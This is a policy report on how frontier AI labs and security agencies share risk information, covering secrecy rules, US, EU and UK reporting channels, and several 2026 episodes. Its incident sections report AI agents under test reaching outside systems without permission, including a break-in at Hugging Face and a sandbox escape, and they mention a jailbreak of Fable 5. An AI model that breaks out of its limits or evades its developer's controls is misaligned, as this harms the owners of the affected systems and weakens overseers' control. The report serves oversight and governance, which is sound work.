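# Sharing Sensitive AI Risk Information Between Frontier Labs and Security Agencies

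## What risk information do labs and security agencies hold, and why is it hard to share?

Frontier AI labs develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, test them for dangerous abilities and watch for customers who misuse them. Security agencies are the government bodies responsible for intelligence, cyber defence and counter-espionage, such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). They track the states, criminals and terrorist groups that might want to use the models' dangerous abilities or steal the models. Judging a risk usually requires knowing both what a model can do and who is trying to do it, but labs and agencies each keep much of their information secret.

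In a letter in early 2025, Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, told the White House science office that its newest model showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development. Its own tests had found this, and exercises with the US and British government AI institutes had confirmed it. Such tests can't show who would use the ability. A lab has no informants in foreign weapons programmes, so it doesn't know which states are stuck at the step that its model makes easier. An intelligence agency may know this but not know that the test took place. In the same letter, Anthropic asked for classified and unclassified channels to the intelligence agencies.

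In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) write that labs lack classified intelligence about states and armed groups, while governments lack the labs' data on suspicious users and a full understanding of the models. They suspect that this is already distorting safety work, noting that some labs publish tests of whether a model could help cause a pandemic but give no detail on chemical weapons or improvised explosives. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how much useful intelligence the agencies hold, because it is classified and most of the people who describe the gap are also proposing a new body to close it. The government's lack of information is easier to establish. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that without visibility into development, a catastrophically dangerous model could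 be released before officials knew it existed.

Secrecy on both sides can also hinder labs and agencies that want to cooperate. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, spent a year probing Claude models for nuclear risks. It then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about reactors or medicine. The agency left out the secrets behind the list and wrote it at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically, but could not give the agency real users' conversations to check it against, so they used several hundred invented ones. The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous examples and raised no false alarms. On live traffic, it did flag some harmless conversations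 about events in the Middle East, which a second tool then cleared.

### Three kinds of information

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Labs test their own models, and so do outside firms and government bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's body for testing frontier models. The lab can act on a bad result most directly, by adding safeguards or holding the model back, but others can act on it too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that a body like CAISI could tell the Department of Homeland Security about a jump in hacking ability so that the department could prepare defences.

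Some of these results go out of date sooner than others. A finding that a model can do something dangerous holds for as long as anyone can run that model with the same safeguards, but a finding that no model can do it yet may fail with the next release or with a cleverer way of prompting an existing model. The next release may already exist. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, points out that the strongest models are undisclosed ones that only company staff can use, which leaves a gap in government testing.

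The harm a leaked evaluation would do depends on which part leaks. A score alone mostly draws attention to a possibility, but the prompts and transcripts behind it may amount to instructions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models can bring people with little bioscience training up to expert level on such tasks. The study acknowledges that publishing this result is itself a hazard, but argues that concealing it would hide the risk from those who have to manage it. The published version gives aggregate results and omits operational details.

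Weapons law also makes information about AI risks harder to gather and share. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers who study whether AI can help with biological or chemical weapons risk accidentally breaking national security laws or treaties, so they often test it on harmless stand-ins, such as making pharmaceuticals. The lab then has no good way to tell how closely the results track a real weapons programme. Someone with classified knowledge might be able to tell, but the lab may hesitate to ask. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) notes that sending findings that fall under export controls can expose a lab to civil and criminal penalties.

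An *incident report* is a notice to an authority that a model or a lab's security has failed in a way that caused or could cause serious harm. The lab normally writes the report because it has the logs. The authority can then warn other likely victims, and other labs can check whether their models share the weakness. The facts needed to contain the damage, such as which accounts were involved and which credentials were stolen, are most useful in the first hours or days. The explanation of why the failure happened takes much longer to work out, but it stays useful for years if the same design is still used elsewhere.

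If a report leaks before the lab has fixed the flaw, other attackers can learn how to exploit it. The leak may also expose users, invite lawsuits and embarrass the company, and CSET expects the fear of embarrassment alone to make firms hesitate. Deliberate publication carries some of the same risks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside reviewers who work within labs, lists security, intellectual property, legal and reputational risks in publishing their findings. The most cautious option it considers is to announce only that a review took place, so outsiders learn nothing about the findings.

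*Threat intelligence* is information about who is attacking or misusing systems, how, and with what aim. Agencies gather it from informants and intercepted communications. Labs gather it from their users' behaviour, and security companies and victims of attacks gather it too. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on the sabotage of AI models, sketches what each side could give the other. Agencies would supply profiles of attackers, evidence tying attacks to particular states and live warnings of operations against the AI industry. Companies would supply incident reports, details of new attack methods and early signs of coordinated campaigns. There is a strong case for pooling threat intelligence because attackers reuse their methods and each victim sees only the attacks against it, as the survey *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) explains.

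Much threat intelligence consists of indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the address of a hostile server or the hash (digital fingerprint) of a malicious file. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine et al., 2023) ranks them by how hard they are for an attacker to change. A trivial edit to a file changes its hash, while new server addresses take more effort and a new method of attack takes the most. If the intelligence leaks, attackers who learn which traces defenders know can change them, making the intelligence worthless to everyone.

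*Learning When to Say Goodbye* (Tostes, Ventura and colleagues, 2023) measured how indicators aged, using almost two years of records from a company with more than 300,000 employees. Watching for an email-related indicator for 38 days was enough to catch 90% of its sightings, but catching every sighting of every type of indicator would have taken 724 days. Hashes stayed useful longer than internet addresses, the reverse of what the ranking by difficulty would suggest, probably because an address can pass to an innocent user while a hash always identifies the same file. Knowledge of a state's aims should last longer than any of these, since a state can change a weapons programme's servers more easily than its purpose. Such knowledge is also the most likely to expose a source if it leaks.

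### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often group together as "information sharing". The Forum is the industry body of Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, these companies signed an agreement to share some risk information with each other.

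| | Timing | Direction | Actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Ongoing, ahead of any particular event | Several ways at once | Industry, researchers, government |
| Incident reporting | After an incident, within a set period | Usually one way, from company to authority | The company; regulators and oversight bodies |
| Incident response | In real time, once someone has spotted the incident | Depends on the case | The company's own teams, affected parties and sometimes agencies |

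Sharing is mostly voluntary and depends on trust, whereas the law usually requires reporting. The Forum's main warning is that firms will say less in a sharing group if mentioning a problem there triggers a duty to report it. A duty to report also does not ensure that the authority has the staff to respond.

The Frontier Model Forum represents companies that would have to report incidents, so it unsurprisingly prefers narrow definitions of an "incident". It reasonably argues that too many trivial reports would make serious ones harder to notice. Under its scheme, however, agencies would learn of near misses and early warning signs only if firms chose to report them. The Forum itself takes no part in mandatory reporting, as it told a US government workshop in May 2026.

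### The vocabulary of secrecy

Governments handle secrets under rules that many AI researchers have never had to learn. To see how these rules fit together, suppose an informant tells an agency that chemists in a foreign weapons programme are asking a commercial AI model questions.

An official first gives the report a *classification level* based on the harm its disclosure could do. The United States has three levels, defined by whether disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security (Confidential), serious damage (Secret), or exceptionally grave damage (Top Secret). A person needs a *security clearance* to read the report, which is a government's finding that it can trust that person with classified information up to a given level. A company's premises also need a clearance before the company can store classified papers there.

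Even people with a security clearance may see a secret only if their work requires it, a rule known as *need to know*. A cleared engineer who runs the safeguards on the model in question has a good claim to see the report, while a cleared colleague who designs data centres has none. If the informant is valuable enough, the agency may put the report into a *compartment*, a set of secrets that only people on a named list may see, whatever their clearance. The safeguards engineer then can't see the report either until their name is added to the list.

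Suppose the informant works for an allied country's service, which passed the report on. Under *originator control*, the agency may not give it to anyone else without the ally's consent, even if it would help the lab. Under American rules, unauthorised disclosure of a foreign government's information is also presumed to harm national security, so an official can't release the report just because it looks harmless.

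An agency can share part of a classified report by using a *tear line*, which marks the point below which the text is suitable for people with lower clearance or none. Below the line, the agency might write that chemists working for a state are asking commercial models about certain reactions, leaving out the informant and perhaps the country. NNSA's list of nuclear signs was in effect this kind of text. The lab can use the information, but it can't judge how good the source is without somebody to ask. Providing that contact is one purpose of *liaison*, a standing arrangement in which two organisations exchange information through named people.

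Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, expects clearances for company staff to remain slow and to go only to US citizens. She thinks it is unrealistic to share secrets widely within labs that employ many foreigners. She proposes a small cleared core, with one-off briefings for some others and tear lines (versions with a lower classification) for the rest. Companies that exchange indicators use a lighter system, the Traffic Light Protocol. Its labels range from red, which restricts information to the people in the original exchange, to clear, which lets it be shared with anyone.

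### Leaks and blind spots

All these rules deal with the same difficulty, which is that anyone given the information could leak it, but anyone excluded may hold the missing piece of evidence. When people who hold different pieces of evidence don't share them, a danger can go unseen. This kind of blind spot is harder to notice than a leak because nobody involved knows what the others have.

The records that Tostes and colleagues studied suggest that senders would choose poorly if they tried to solve this problem by picking the right readers in advance. The company held about 14 million indicators, of which 5,789, or roughly one in 2,400, turned up in its systems over the whole period. Those indicators first appeared there an average of 83 days after they were created. A sender could hardly have predicted which ones would matter to the company.

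Wider circulation can also reduce what every reader gets, even if nothing leaks. In the experience of Paine and colleagues, people censor themselves more when they share with larger groups, or with groups whose members don't trust one another. Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 practitioners at five organisations, and 17 named the exposure of private information as a difficulty in sharing. The sample is small, but the difficulty is real, because analysts must remove enough from a report to protect the victim while leaving enough for the recipient to use. Automation only partly helps. The language models that Vasan and colleagues tested removed nearly every identifying detail when told to put privacy first, but they did not account for what a recipient would still need.

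The two risks can be roughly quantified and compared, but labs and agencies would still weigh them differently because each has other interests to protect. For a lab, a capability result is also a commercial secret, since it shows competitors how far the company has got, and CSET expects firms to resist disclosure for that reason. Firms may also fear what the government will do with the results. In June 2026, after the Commerce Department had put export controls on two Anthropic models, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the best American labs might become wary of showing their most capable models.

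Agencies attack networks as well as defend them. An intelligence service that knows of an unrepaired software flaw can use it to get into a foreign network until the maker repairs the flaw. *AI Integrity* proposes that agencies warn labs of such flaws where they affect AI infrastructure, but agencies would lose some of their tools by doing so. A former official quoted in *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) listed "blowing up cyber exploits" alongside getting people killed as harms of careless declassification.

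The NSA does both jobs, and it now has a formal role in testing AI. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes it one of the agencies that build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A lab that reports a model's ability to find software flaws may therefore be reporting to an agency that has its own uses for those flaws. Hersman would keep her proposed exchange between labs and agencies separate from foreign intelligence collection, but the NSA would still take part in the exchange.

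## What channels already link labs and governments?

Most channels between frontier labs and governments carry information from the lab to the government, and most are voluntary for the lab. The legal duties to report come from the European Union and individual US states, and those reports go to regulators or emergency officials rather than to security agencies. Governments send much less information to labs. President Trump issued two directives on AI and security in June 2026, and only one of them mentions giving labs threat intelligence.

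### Testing at CAISI

CAISI's testing agreements are the oldest of the US channels. In August 2024, when the centre was still called the US AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give it access to major new models before and after public release. The centre planned to suggest ways to make the models safer. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed in May 2026 to provide early access, for reviews of cybersecurity, misuse and wider national security risks.

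Labs get useful information from government testing. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Findings like these are easy for a government to share because they concern the lab's own product and come from tests, so sharing them puts no informant at risk.

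It is harder to tell how much testing happens. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. Outsiders therefore know of an evaluation only if CAISI or the lab decides to publish it.

In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI now appears in federal guidance under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

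### Early access under Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, added a second testing channel alongside CAISI, a civilian body. The new channel is centred on the NSA. Once the agencies have built their classified benchmark, the NSA director, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold for a covered frontier model. A lab can ask the government whether a model still in development will meet that threshold. If it will, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which the lab and the government choose together. These partners get the model early so that they can use it to secure critical infrastructure.

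So the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. Every step is voluntary, and the order's terms bar its use to create a mandatory licence. The order also requires protections for the lab while the government has the model, including rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider risk.

The White House order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A lab could therefore submit a model and learn that the model had crossed the threshold without learning which tests it had passed. The channel also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not become a covered frontier model.

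According to the Congressional Research Service, the scheme could also miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. Labs taking part may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and test results. The agencies had until August 1 to design the framework. On September 9, a coalition was still asking the White House to release it, in a letter published by ARI (2026), an AI policy advocacy group.

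### The clearinghouse

The same order required the Treasury to work with the NSA, the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends US civilian networks, to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse by July 2. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to find and confirm software flaws, keep teams from duplicating each other's searches, decide which flaws to fix first, and coordinate the distribution of patches.

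The clearinghouse is more reciprocal than the other channels, since a company that contributes flaws may also receive repairs. But it carries information about software vulnerabilities, such as a bug in a hospital's records system, and has no stated role in sharing what a model can do or who is trying to steal it. Funding may also be a problem. The order gave the clearinghouse no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the 2027 financial year. The Service also warned that concentrating sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers.

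### Threat intelligence under NSPM-11

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed the national security memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), known as NSPM-11. Most of it is about getting AI into the military and intelligence agencies quickly, but Section 4(c) is about protecting the labs. It gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships are meant to help secure the most advanced American AI, including against malicious distillation, in which an attacker trains a copy of a model on the original's answers.

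The section lists what agencies could offer:

- threat intelligence
- joint exercises in attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses
- help with vetting staff
- joint research on security that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and cyber protection for data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors

This nearly matches the list of things that labs lack, but the memorandum says only that partnerships "may include" them. The agencies must seek partners, but an agency could comply by offering a company a training exercise and no intelligence. The section also doesn't specify the classification level of any intelligence that would be shared. The memorandum's classified annex may go further.

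Section 4(e) of NSPM-11 requires the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens the United States. The Secretary of State must then plan how to share the findings with "allies and partners". The section does not mention sharing them with American labs.

### The Accord and the demand for incident reports

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. A company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee everyone involved. The auditor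 reports to that committee, and none of the four layers requires a company to report anything to the government.

Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies committed to having an internal safety team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The government will know that the auditors exist, but the companies have not promised to send it the auditors' findings.

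Ten days after the signing, the administration demanded more. Anthropic had just reported that models under test had used live government systems without permission, and the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, printed the full statement, which calls notification "not optional". They noted that it gave no penalties or means of enforcement. It refers to a memorandum of understanding with the labs but cites no statute. In late November, Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, wrote that companies still decided how, when and what to report.

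The task force gave Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, the job of setting up a system to receive reports. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and other problems. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), so its 120 days run until mid-February 2027.

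One day later, NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency), NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance with a different emphasis, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The ninth of its ten practices is "Notify Government". The guidance concerns *control incidents*, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it harms no one outside the lab. However, the guidance does not treat an action as the primary cause of a control incident if an attacker tricked the agent into it.

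The guidance also defines a *near-miss* as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the guidance sets up channels for sharing both incidents and near-misses with the three agencies, and argues that near-misses matter because they reveal which failures keep almost happening. The Frontier Model Forum wants this kind of early warning to stay voluntary, and under the guidance it is. However, a lab may be unsure where to send a report. A jailbreak belongs in Michael's planned system and an agent's unprompted escape fits the agencies' guidance, but in the first hours the lab may not know which has happened.

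### Sharing between labs

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 links labs to each other, and governments are not party to it. It covers three categories:

- vulnerabilities in models, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning (corrupting a model through its training data)
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them
- capabilities of concern, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and acting autonomously

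The definition of a threat in the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is narrow. It clearly covers someone trying to steal a model, but might not cover a customer who uses an ordinary account to plan an attack on a power station. The other labs may hear of such a case only if it also involves a jailbreak or reveals a new capability. Before the agreement, the Forum had helped notify researchers at other firms about OpenAI's threat intelligence reports, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

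In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum used some of it to develop resources on prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful biology and cyber work. The report did not give the number of exchanges or an example of an attack that one prevented, so although the channel evidently works, outsiders cannot tell how well. A few months earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, had found the details of the channel's implementation and use "unclear".

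The agreement also limits how members can use the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, such as improving safeguards, testing models and detecting attackers, but passing the information to a government agency isn't one of them. If one lab told another that a foreign group was attacking models, the NSA might hear of it only from the first lab. In May 2026, the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments and planned to admit other frontier companies.

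### Duties to report in law

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and possible remedies, "without undue delay". Its Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines that start when the company learns that its model was involved. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, set their own deadlines.

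| Law | What triggers a report | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days | Same |
| | A death | 10 days | Same |
| | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same |
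| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days | California Office of Emergency Services |
| | Such an incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours | New York State |

The rules differ more in what must be reported than in how quickly. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model and kept it, SB 53 would not require a report, but a company following the EU Code would have to report the theft within five days. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially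 higher risk of catastrophe.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI notified the EU, but California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes both responses and adds that the EU system doesn't require an independent investigation. California is still working out how to apply its law, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices to affect AI governance well beyond California.

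One duty in SB 53 applies before anything has gone wrong. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, by default every three months. This partly addresses the problem of powerful models that only staff can use. But the office lacks the NSA's knowledge of foreign attackers and has little reason to ask the questions that the NSA would. The law allows California to pass incident reports to the federal government but does not require it to.

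### What labs promise on their own

Some labs have made promises to governments in their own safety policies, which they can rewrite. Google DeepMind says in its Frontier Safety Framework that it aims to inform appropriate authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. From October 2024, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to notify the US government if a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection. Anthropic's promise had the clearer trigger, since Google DeepMind's depends on the company first deciding that its own safeguards are inadequate.

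Labs have also begun to write their own rules for incidents. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, September 2026) covers one such scheme, which OpenAI released when it disclosed six new incidents. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a model's evasion of its developer's controls as a loss of control. Its definition also covers autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, wording that closely follows SB 53. Shared definitions should make different labs' reports easier to compare.

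### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests models under voluntary arrangements with the labs. By the end of 2025, it had tested more than 30 leading models. It can get more access than an ordinary customer. To test OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, the Institute received versions of models without their usual refusals and could read the reasoning of the company's safety monitors. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

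The Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, also has formal ties to security agencies. When the government renamed it in February 2025, it said that the Institute would work with the national security community and build on the NCSC's expertise. The Institute and the NCSC also take part in the Laboratory for AI Security Research with GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that the NCSC belongs to. Through these ties, a British agency's knowledge of attackers could plausibly shape the tests that a lab's model undergoes. The lab would see the test results but would not necessarily learn which threat had prompted the tests.

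### The channels compared

| Channel | What passes | Main direction | Secrecy | Duty or choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Model access; test findings | Lab to government, with findings back | Confidential unless published | Choice |
| Executive Order 14409, early access | Covered frontier models; some assessments | Lab to government | Classified benchmark | Choice |
| AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Software flaws and patches | Both ways | Not specified in the order | Choice |
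| NSPM-11, section 4(c) | Possibly threat intelligence, joint testing and vetting help | Government to lab | Not specified in the section | Agencies must seek partners; labs may refuse |
| White House Accord | Audit and monitoring results | Within the company | Internal | Choice |
| Federal incident notification | Incidents and near-misses | Lab to government | System still being designed in October | Guidance is voluntary; the task force demands notice but names no penalty |
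| Frontier Model Forum | Vulnerabilities, threats, capabilities | Lab to lab | Confidential, with limits on use | Choice |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | Lab to regulator | Confidential | Duty |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Serious incidents; in California, also risk summaries | Lab to state | California exempts reports from public-records requests | Duty; New York's begins in January 2027 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Model access; test findings | Lab to government, with findings back | Confidential unless published | Choice |

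Membership differs across these channels. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but are not among the Accord's six signatories, while Nvidia and xAI signed the Accord but were not among the Forum's members in May 2026. A warning that reaches one group can therefore miss a company in the other. Smaller developers and people who run freely available models may belong to neither. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that both groups need independent incident reporting too. They cite a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that freely available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

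Labs have a weaker channel for sharing biological and chemical risks than cyber risks. A lab that finds a dangerous jump in a model's hacking ability can use CAISI, the NSA's benchmark or the clearinghouse. The June executive order creates no equivalent benchmark or clearinghouse for biological ability, so a lab that finds a jump there must rely on CAISI, its British counterpart or its own contacts.

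The widest gap is in what governments promise labs. Labs get test findings back and may get software patches, but the only provision for telling a lab which foreign service is trying to steal its model is in NSPM-11, which says that government support "may include" such information. Even that could depend on the lab's other dealings with the government. The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including one that no company should be able to switch off an AI system the military relies on. Agencies can make exceptions for sharing threat intelligence, but each exception lasts a year at most.

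## What happened when labs brought serious findings to governments?

In 2026, the US government had to respond to serious findings about frontier models three times. In June, it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two new models, and the company withdrew them from everyone. Over the summer, models being tested at several labs reached real systems outside the companies. From the summer until December, labs and officials kept quiet about AI's progress towards breaking encryption.

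### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In spring 2026, Anthropic concluded that its Mythos model's hacking ability made it too dangerous to release generally. As Hersman describes, the company instead set up Project Glasswing, which gave cyber defenders controlled access to the model to give them a head start on attackers. On June 9, the company launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards in some areas.

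Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export control directive from the government, according to a statement the company released that evening (reposted in Willison, 2026). The directive cited national security authorities and told Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

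Although the order covered only foreigners, Anthropic shut the models down for all customers. Under export law, letting a foreign national use controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that this may extend to a customer's foreign employees and contractors, and to software that sends requests to the model automatically. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of the person behind each request, and it did not try to sort users that way.

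Amazon, not Anthropic, apparently brought the finding behind the order to the government. According to techyes' *Anthropic fable mythos ban ai shutdown* (2026), which relies on unnamed reports, Amazon had talked to the White House about researchers who said they could get Fable 5 to provide information useful in cyberattacks. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members had agreed to share this kind of weakness with each other. If the reports are right, the government still issued an order within three days of the launch, despite that channel.

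Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order, calling the trigger a narrow, non-universal jailbreak, one that works for some requests without disabling the safeguards generally. The government's public account was much vaguer. Fortune (2026) reports that when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. He was describing the outcome, so his remark doesn't show whether the original danger justified the order.

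Both accounts could be true. A jailbreak that works on only a few requests would still matter if those requests were the dangerous ones. Judging that would require comparing the jailbreak's output with what attackers can already do, using evidence from both the company and the agencies. The government had good reason to keep a working jailbreak out of a public document, but less reason to leave the details out of a letter to the one company that could fix it, unless the details would have exposed a source.

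Access returned in stages. In late June, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 back to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Semafor, a news site, reported that there were more than 100 of them, including major corporations and government agencies, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. On June 30, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that customers got Fable 5 back on July 1 through Anthropic's own platforms, including its programming tool, Claude Code.

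The shutdown lasted almost three weeks for most users. For part of that time, it deprived defenders of a tool that might have helped them, the opposite of Project Glasswing's purpose. The early-access process that President Trump had ordered ten days before the directive was not ready. Export controls were available immediately, but they are designed to keep technology from foreigners and provide no way to investigate a disputed flaw.

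Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game" in which government and industry improvised the rules without a shared factual basis. She uses it to argue for a fusion centre, a permanent body in which labs and agencies would pool risk information, so she has a reason to stress the disorder. But the sequence of events supports her description. Anthropic learned of a legal order before it received a written explanation, and the company and the government then spent more than two weeks settling what had to change.

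### The test incidents of summer 2026

During the summer, models under test at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached real systems belonging to other organisations. Unlike the Fable jailbreak, these incidents had already affected outsiders, so the labs had to consider the owners of those systems as well as the government.

OpenAI reported its agents' break-in at Hugging Face to the EU, but the reporting rules in the EU, California and New York do not list the owner of the breached system as a recipient of such reports. An owner who hasn't noticed the intrusion may therefore depend on the lab or an official to tell them.

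*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that by August 18 OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which a lab tests a model. A pause like this helps an agency judge how seriously a lab takes a failure, so a report that described only the intrusion would omit useful evidence.

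The White House demanded incident reports and the agencies issued guidance on notification only in October, after Anthropic's disclosure had shown that the government itself was affected. During the summer, the labs had to decide without that guidance what was worth reporting. Those decisions also shaped what outsiders could learn. A lab has the logs of its own tests, and the owner of the affected system has, at best, the traces the model left there. Neither set of records alone shows both what the model was trying to do and what it damaged. Unless an independent investigation combines them, the public record of an incident consists largely of what the company chose to describe.

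### The encryption findings

Much of the encryption that protects payments and private messages relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a useful amount of time. In summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

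The labs later confirmed part of this. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) wrote that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and so have always existed. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the government promptly. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot check how long the companies took to report them.

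The Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the research and use it to break encryption. That fear is reasonable, since the labs are responsible for their own security. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the New York Times reported that the NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency.

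Accounts differ slightly on whether every lab complied with the pause. VandeHei found it unclear, but Reuters' sources, cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said that all three had. One source said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November. If these dates are right, Anthropic did not pause until some time after the first summer conversations.

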